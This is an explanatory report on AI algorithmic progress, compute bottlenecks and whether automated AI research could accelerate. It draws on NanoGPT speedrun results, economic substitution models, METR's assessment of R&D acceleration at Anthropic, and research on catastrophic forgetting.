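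The contest measures time, so some of the speedup comes from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that this kind of gain is limited, because a program cannot use more than 100 percent of a chip's speed. A program that already runs at 40 percent can become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, have each used the speedrun to estimate progress over the longer period since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. According to METR, both found that efficiency in FLOP had improved only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

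The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent working with a human partner. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but many recent human contributions were no deeper. One agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored one of its settings.

To compare human and AI costs, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated from their answers that a 1 percent speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time went on ideas that failed, The Decoder reports. METR then gave six AI models more than $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their progress soon levelled off. Beyond a budget of about $3,000 at most, people would have achieved more for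 the same money. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up was probably wasteful.

Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. They used 14,000 hours on H200 chips for this 2 percent improvement. People later got down to 2,600 steps. Starting from 3,290 steps, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which Prime Intellect counts as 82 percent of the way to the human record. Whether agents could drive progress in algorithms without people also depends on how many experiments they can run.

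### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the yearly rates above rest on the assumption that an improvement reduces compute by the same factor for models of any size. For example, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

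They began with a small *Transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time back to an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. They also measured the gain from switching to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, which reads text one fragment at a time and carries a running summary forward. Together, the switch and the other improvements reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

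Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes to see whether the gap between them depended on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. For each, the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as a power of compute, *C*^(−*p*), and *p* is larger for the Transformer. The advantage of the better design then grows in proportion to

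*C*^(1 − *p*(old)/*p*(new)).

If the old exponent were 80 percent of the new one, for instance, the advantage would grow as *C*^0.2. Every thousandfold increase in compute would then make the advantage four times larger, even without further inventions.

A second improvement came from better dividing the compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published advice on how to do this. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the advice gave too little to text, and they trained a model called Chinchilla using a corrected split. As with the first improvement, scale mattered, because the old advice wasted little compute on small models but a lot on large ones.

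When the estimates are extrapolated to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other improvements counted a 2.6-fold gain. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, however, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

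This makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. In one example, a series of ever larger Transformers all use *mixture of experts*, a design in which each word fragment passes through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this always halves the compute needed. The series seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

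The figures for 2023 are uncertain because they extrapolate across at least five powers of ten from small experiments. The largest networks had fewer than 30 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. A small error in the exponent would change the figures considerably. The LSTMs might also have done better with other settings, as researchers have studied them much less at scale. The paper leaves out post-training and everything after 2023.

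On the other hand, it may understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts also grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in another. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, also seems to work badly on small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success.

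### Do algorithms replace compute or need it?

Cunningham and colleagues express the disagreement in two equations. *C* now stands for a model's capabilities, *A* for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for training compute. In the usual model,

*C* = *A* × *T*,

so better algorithms can replace compute without limit. At the opposite extreme,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them. The table compares the equations, with both quantities starting at 100 in arbitrary units.

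| Change | *C* = *A* × *T* | *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms ten times better | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten times more compute | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Algorithms and compute have grown together for the past decade, and when they do, both equations give the same answer. That makes it hard to tell from the historical record what would happen if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's experiments rule out the first equation, and they offer the second only as an extreme case, so the true relationship is probably somewhere between the two.

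They also suggest another explanation for the experiments. Researchers knew that they would soon have more compute, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers could turn to methods of the second kind, as academics with few chips already do to some extent, and progress might continue.

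The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of what such an effort can achieve, because its contestants work at a small, fixed scale. They achieved a 31-fold speedup in under two years, but most of it came from adopting existing methods, many of them developed by people with more compute, so it supports this reply less than it appears to. The contest's own inventions produced a 1.6-fold speedup, or about 30 percent a year. However, the results of volunteers working on one small model are a weak guide to what a large company would find if it had to.

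Forethought estimates how much the historical rate of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, using the somewhat higher figures in an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient for developers whose compute kept growing, but only 155 times more efficient for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, an advance that may not be repeated.

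Forethought also gives a reason why future progress could be faster than this. If each new level of compute makes new methods possible, laboratories that stopped adding chips now would have far more left to discover than laboratories that had stopped at 10^18 FLOP. In that case, the past rate of progress at small scale may be a poor guide to the rate at large scale.

### Better data

AI capabilities have continued to improve during periods when training compute grew little. Anson Ho thinks better data probably explains this more easily than scale does. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. As an example, he compared Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later model Qwen3, which has a nearly identical design and training method but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference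 to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people care about and test.

Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Newer models also learn from mathematics and programming exercises, many of them written by other models, and from worked examples that companies pay experts to produce. Millidge estimated that two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion. He admitted that his case relied more on experience than detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment in which researchers would train old and new model designs on both old and new data.

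In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data had reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

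This supports Millidge, at least for small models. Patel and Han warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, an effect that an experiment at one small scale cannot measure. The 1.57-fold rate is lower than most estimates partly for these reasons, and partly because the experiment left out post-training, expert-written examples and AI-generated text.

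Millidge's argument does not support the claim that AI must wait for a new kind of chip, because better data don't require one. But it does make software progress look less like a free substitute for hardware. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Text written by AI takes inference compute to produce, and expert examples take money and time. Millidge also suspected that a model that needs expert examples of every skill still lacks the general ability to learn that a human-level AI would have.

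### How large a gap could software close?

Cotra's anchors provide a concrete test because they estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods. The largest training run with a published estimate, Grok 4's in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table converts this figure into effective compute at 2020 efficiency and compares it with 10^32 FLOP, the median for the lowest neural network anchor.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute of Grok 4 | Remaining shortfall | Years for software alone to close it |
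|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 26,000-fold | 25 |
| 3-fold | 10^29 FLOP | 800-fold | 6 |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10^31 FLOP | 2-fold | less than 1 |

If efficiency gains were threefold or more, Grok 4 had already passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP. The tenfold row probably overstates the gains, because Ho's guess is about recent progress and he is unsure how fast efficiency improved before post-training became so important.

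The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate while compute stays fixed, but Gundlach's results cast doubt on this. The evidence from small, fixed scales suggests slower gains, of about 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP and about 550-fold at 10^18 FLOP if the 155-fold gain there continued at the same pace. On that basis, software alone could plausibly make up for a hundredfold shortage of hardware in about ten years. A millionfold shortage would probably take several decades, unless someone found another improvement as important as the Transformer.

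But computing power is still growing, and developers can combine it with better algorithms. If training compute grew only twofold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.1-fold, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year and close a millionfold gap in about ten years. Methods like the Transformer need more computing power to show their full value, but ordinary chips can supply it.

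## Could automated AI research speed up without more chips?

People, sometimes with help from AI, found most of the better algorithms of the past decade. If AI took over that work, a laboratory could multiply its research staff without hiring anyone by running thousands of copies of a model. But testing an idea for a better network requires training a network, and all the copies would have to share the same chips for their experiments. A *compute bottleneck* is a point at which adding human or AI researchers brings little progress because the computing power available for experiments is fixed.

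This is a more careful version of the claim that computers are too weak. Someone who holds it can accept that AI may one day do all the research and still expect progress to go little faster than the supply of chips allows.

### Labour and experiments

Economists often use the following formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

*F* = [*aL*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*E*^*r*]^(1/*r*).

*L* is research labour, *E* is experimental compute, and *F* is the research effort they produce together, all relative to today's amounts. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, expresses how much labour contributes at present. How easily one input can replace the other depends on *r*, which economists usually convert into the *elasticity of substitution*, *s* = 1/(1 − *r*). If *s* is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.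 The larger *s* is, the more easily labour can make up for missing experiments. When *s* is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight (*a* = 0.5), and that AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If *s* is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and

*F* = [0.5 × 1,000^(−1) + 0.5]^(−1) = 1/0.5005 ≈ 2.

If *s* is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and

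*F* = [0.5 × 1,000^0.5 + 0.5]^2 ≈ 266.

The table shows how many times research effort rises for different amounts of labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Research effort can never rise above (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) times its present level if the elasticity is below 1, but has no such ceiling if it is 1 or more. With only ten times the labour, research effort would rise to between 1.8 and 4.3 times its present level for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. Laboratories where AI has multiplied labour a few times over would therefore see roughly similar results at either elasticity, so their experience so far is a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase.

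The ceiling also depends on the weight *a*. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If *a* is a third instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to below 8.

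### Evidence from four AI companies

A direct way to measure the elasticity would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and computing time and compare what they achieve. Nobody has published such an experiment, which would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used prices instead. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants its research done at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher. If compute can easily do the work of people, the company will buy a great deal more. The formula above then implies that

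ln(*K*/*H*) = *s* × ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by *s* percent.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 data points from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58. At that value, with the two weighted equally, multiplying labour by 1,000 without adding chips would multiply research effort by about 330, and a shortage of chips would do little to stop AI from speeding up its own development.

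Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As models grow, researchers may need to test their ideas on larger models, so the same amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments. With this change, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a million extra AI researchers would contribute nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

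The estimates differ because, relative to wages, the price of a calculation fell while the price of an experiment rose. Companies bought far more calculation per employee as it became much cheaper, which is what they would do if chips could replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments close to their size became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as the price of these experiments rose, so they probably can't do without it.

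Neither estimate is very trustworthy. The one based on raw compute has better data behind it, but if it were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer. Companies do not publish their past research compute, so for the estimate based on experiments, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the estimate would not change. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites.

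The disagreement matters because Whitfill and Wu's theoretical result in the same paper shows that the elasticity determines when AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could make algorithms improve explosively. With an elasticity above 1, this could happen if AI labour grew fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, every improvement would have to make further improvements so much easier that a constant team of humans could set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. History supports their view, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

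### More progress from each experiment

An elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the speed-up could still be large. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the case in which *r* is −0.2, so that *s* is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. Laboratories would still make what is now a year's progress in about 12 days, so self-improvement could be rapid despite the bottleneck.

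Davidson also doubts that the formula works for such extreme cases. Economists have mostly estimated it from ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment changes modestly. Nobody has observed a workforce grow a millionfold and become much cleverer while its equipment stayed the same. Over time, a company with plenty of labour and few machines can also reorganise its work to suit that mix.

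In AI research, such a reorganisation would mean planning experiments more carefully. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI labour could save compute by removing subtle bugs before a run begins, watching every run constantly and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. It could also make the average experiment as informative as the best ones are now. Some thought these savings would be small, while others thought they could be very significant.

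The savings would probably be greatest for small experiments, where writing the code tends to cost more than running it. Researchers could also run many of them. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, excluding the final training runs of its released models, would have paid for about nine more such runs. The same money would have paid for about 9,000 tests at a thousandth of the size, but the interviewed researchers were unsure how often many small experiments could replace a large one. Some algorithms work well only at large scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs showed, so researchers could abandon a good algorithm after a small test.

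More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same method improves the laboratory's largest model. If researchers always need to test ideas on models close to their best one, and the laboratory trains that model with all the compute it can get, they gain no extra experiments.

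A thought experiment gives another reason to doubt that AI research needs labour and large experiments in fixed proportions. Imagine a civilisation whose AI researchers think ten times more slowly than ours and whose best researcher is about as good as our average one. If the proportions were fixed, these researchers would have more computing power than they could use and would never ask for more chips. Human researchers constantly ask for more chips, so on this view computing power already limits them and extra thinking would not help. It would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking stopped being useful just at the human level.

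However, this coincidence is to be expected, because companies choose both how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. If researchers had more compute than they could use, the company would hire more researchers, and if they were waiting for chips, it would buy more chips. A well-run laboratory should therefore always be close to needing more of both. The thought experiment still counts against an elasticity of exactly zero, because slower or less able researchers presumably could not have achieved the same results with the same chips. It does not show whether the true figure is 0.5 or 2.

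AI agents would also have to choose experiments well to save compute in these ways. The agents in the shadow evaluations did not, so for now, adding more agents would not necessarily make better use of chips.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

Even if computing power didn't limit research, an acceleration could fade because good ideas become harder to find. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the *return to research*, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

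In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. If the return is exactly 1, the larger workforce just makes up for the harder problems, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. If the return is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last. If it is 0.8, each takes about 19 percent more. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, which make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient, would then take:

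- about 6 months with a return of 1.2
- 10 months with a return of 1
- about 25 months with a return of 0.8.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the return could plausibly exceed 1, so fully automated research might accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how far this acceleration would go before approaching the limits of what software can do. They thought that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

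Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many tests. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms raise a model's score, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

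return to research × growth in research effort per point × points per unit of growth in efficiency > 1.

They estimated two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and chips, had both risen about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. For the last term they used the relationship between models' scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more compute does. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the score. With a return of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for progress to keep its pace, which is roughly 15 percent more effort for every point.

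Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer version had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. For spring 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching it would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

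The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it means Anthropic would be as well off without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

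Research effort also grows less than people's productivity, because much of that effort comes from experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2.1, and the estimate falls from 9 percent per point to about 5 percent.

The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. That rate is the only assumption that changes in the table.

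| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | about 40 percent |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, the 9 percent estimate is above the threshold. But this comparison may overstate the return, because the tenfold rate is recent and research inputs have probably also been growing faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If total research inputs had grown fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 11 percent.

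Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not sustaining itself but was getting stronger, since each recent point of ability seems to add more to research than earlier points did. Naam was more pessimistic, arguing in September 2026 that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts it improves least would limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that lasts until those parts account for most of the resources training uses. AI is most likely to advance this way on tasks with clear scores. It might rapidly get better at optimising programs and proving theorems while its judgement and its ability to learn in unfamiliar settings improved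 much more slowly.

The calculation also leaves out money. A more capable model brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to train an even more capable one. This wider loop could sustain an acceleration when better software alone could not. It needs more chips, but they can be the same kind that companies already buy.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for such an acceleration inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and the company's spending on running AI agents. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

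METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of the scores are from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz says that a single jump with Claude Mythos could still explain the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models make this explanation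 hard to maintain.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR lists several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

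METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Employees using the most capable internal model also credited AI with making them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

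A twelvefold gain may not meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, although it looks large enough, because the newest models score higher than Opus 4.8 and the gain is therefore spread over more than 16 points. The answers came partly from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR found them hard to interpret. If people had really become 12 times as productive at everything that matters, research should have sped up almost fourfold, assuming a labour weight of 0.55 and an elasticity of 1. If progress only doubled, that would suggest that something other than labour was holding research back. Exaggerated answers, harder problems and a compute bottleneck could each explain the difference.

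METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it got more detailed information. METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

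Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him explaining that the details were "commercially sensitive" and might give others "a road map" for going faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR warns that much of the withheld evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

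The conclusion still carries some weight because METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and past progress depended on growing compute. Others had also expected less. In 2025, METR asked specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The specialists' median answer was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. A doubling at one company by October 2026 does not show that the rate will triple, but it makes a tripling seem less unlikely.

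Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

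Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It might not compound, because a laboratory that doubles its speed once by giving its staff a good new tool might not double it again. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether it would.

### The part that compute still played

METR found that training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year in autumn 2026.

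If training compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would have been growing 12-fold. Scores on the index rise by about the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so for scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold rather than threefold.

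If Anthropic could get no more chips but efficiency still rose 36-fold a year, scores would rise about 1.4 times as fast as they did before the acceleration. That is more than a quarter slower than the accelerated pace. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly without extra chips for experiments. It also doesn't account for evidence that the most important algorithms of the past decade reached their full value only as compute grew.

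Experimental compute may account for part of the acceleration as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, since they will have more ideas worth testing. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

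labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This is the formula from the start of the section with an elasticity of 1. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, as METR's estimate implies, AI labour accounts for about 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts the share at less than half, compared with METR's 80 percent, and says that the conclusion does not depend on this equation. However, the argument infers the increase in Anthropic's research compute from what the company had reason to do, and Anthropic has not published how much it actually added.

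AI agents that write code or plan experiments use inference compute that could have run experiments instead. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between running more agents and testing more of their ideas, but one that keeps adding chips can do both. METR found no clear bottleneck for the coming year at a company that was adding chips quickly, so its finding is weaker evidence about what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped.

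## Do neural networks have to change first?

Even with all the chips a laboratory could want, its neural networks might be unable to improve themselves without help. Better neural networks are one of the three advances that self-improving AI is popularly said to need. Critics of current networks mostly point out that they need far more examples than people do and normally stop learning once their developers finish training them.

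### Learning from few examples

Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). By 13, they may have heard about 100 million. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion word fragments. Even allowing for the difference between words and fragments, that is more than 100,000 times what a 13-year-old may have heard.

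Frank found that children get better at learning words as they grow, while language models do not. The evidence came from parents' reports of what 1,841 young children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child can say a given word are proportional to

*t*^κ,

where *t* is the child's age and κ measures how much the learning accelerates. If κ were 1, every hour of speech would count equally, and the odds would double between the ages of 15 and 30 months. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At a value of 11, the odds rise about 2,000-fold over the same 15 months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

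Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed at about 1, so they did not become more efficient learners during training. Children's memory and processing speed change substantially in their first three years, and children also use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank considers both possible causes of the acceleration, but the study compared statistical fits and did not test causes.

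Children can also see and touch the things people talk about, which a transcript leaves out. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained only on transcripts of individual children's experience. Their grammar improved acceptably with more text, but they did less well on meaning and world knowledge. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models' training data.

A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, so it needs huge amounts of data mainly during training. This need is less of a problem for skills such as programming, where software can generate and check millions of exercises, than for skills with few recorded examples. One such skill is training the largest models, which only a handful of companies have ever done.

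### Why new training erases old skills

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model in use to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The model can use what it learned in training and what is in its current input, but its weights retain nothing from a conversation once it leaves the input.

Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. The trouble is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, which researchers first described in 1989. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

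1. Both weights are 1, so the network answers 2 to the inputs (1, 1). This is correct.
2. The network now has to learn that the answer to (1, 0) is 3. The second input is 0, so only the first weight affects the error, and training raises that weight to 3.
3. The new answer is right, but the network now answers 4 to (1, 1).

Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers. The training program doesn't find them because it no longer includes the old example when it calculates the error. The network could have stored both facts, and a faster computer would only have reached the wrong weights sooner.

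One remedy is *rehearsal*, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small network, it would lead to the weights 3 and −1. Rehearsal takes extra compute because the model has to process old examples again. Another remedy is to limit how much the weights can change. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) explains that a model forgets in proportion to how far an update moves it. In its experiments, models were taught twenty facts one after another. The models no longer used the facts they had forgotten, but for some of these facts they still gave the right words a raised probability.

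Making language models larger does not seem to solve the problem of forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as they grow. SEAL, which writes its own training material, also forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. The brain may avoid this by using two regions that learn at different speeds. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

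### Memory outside the weights

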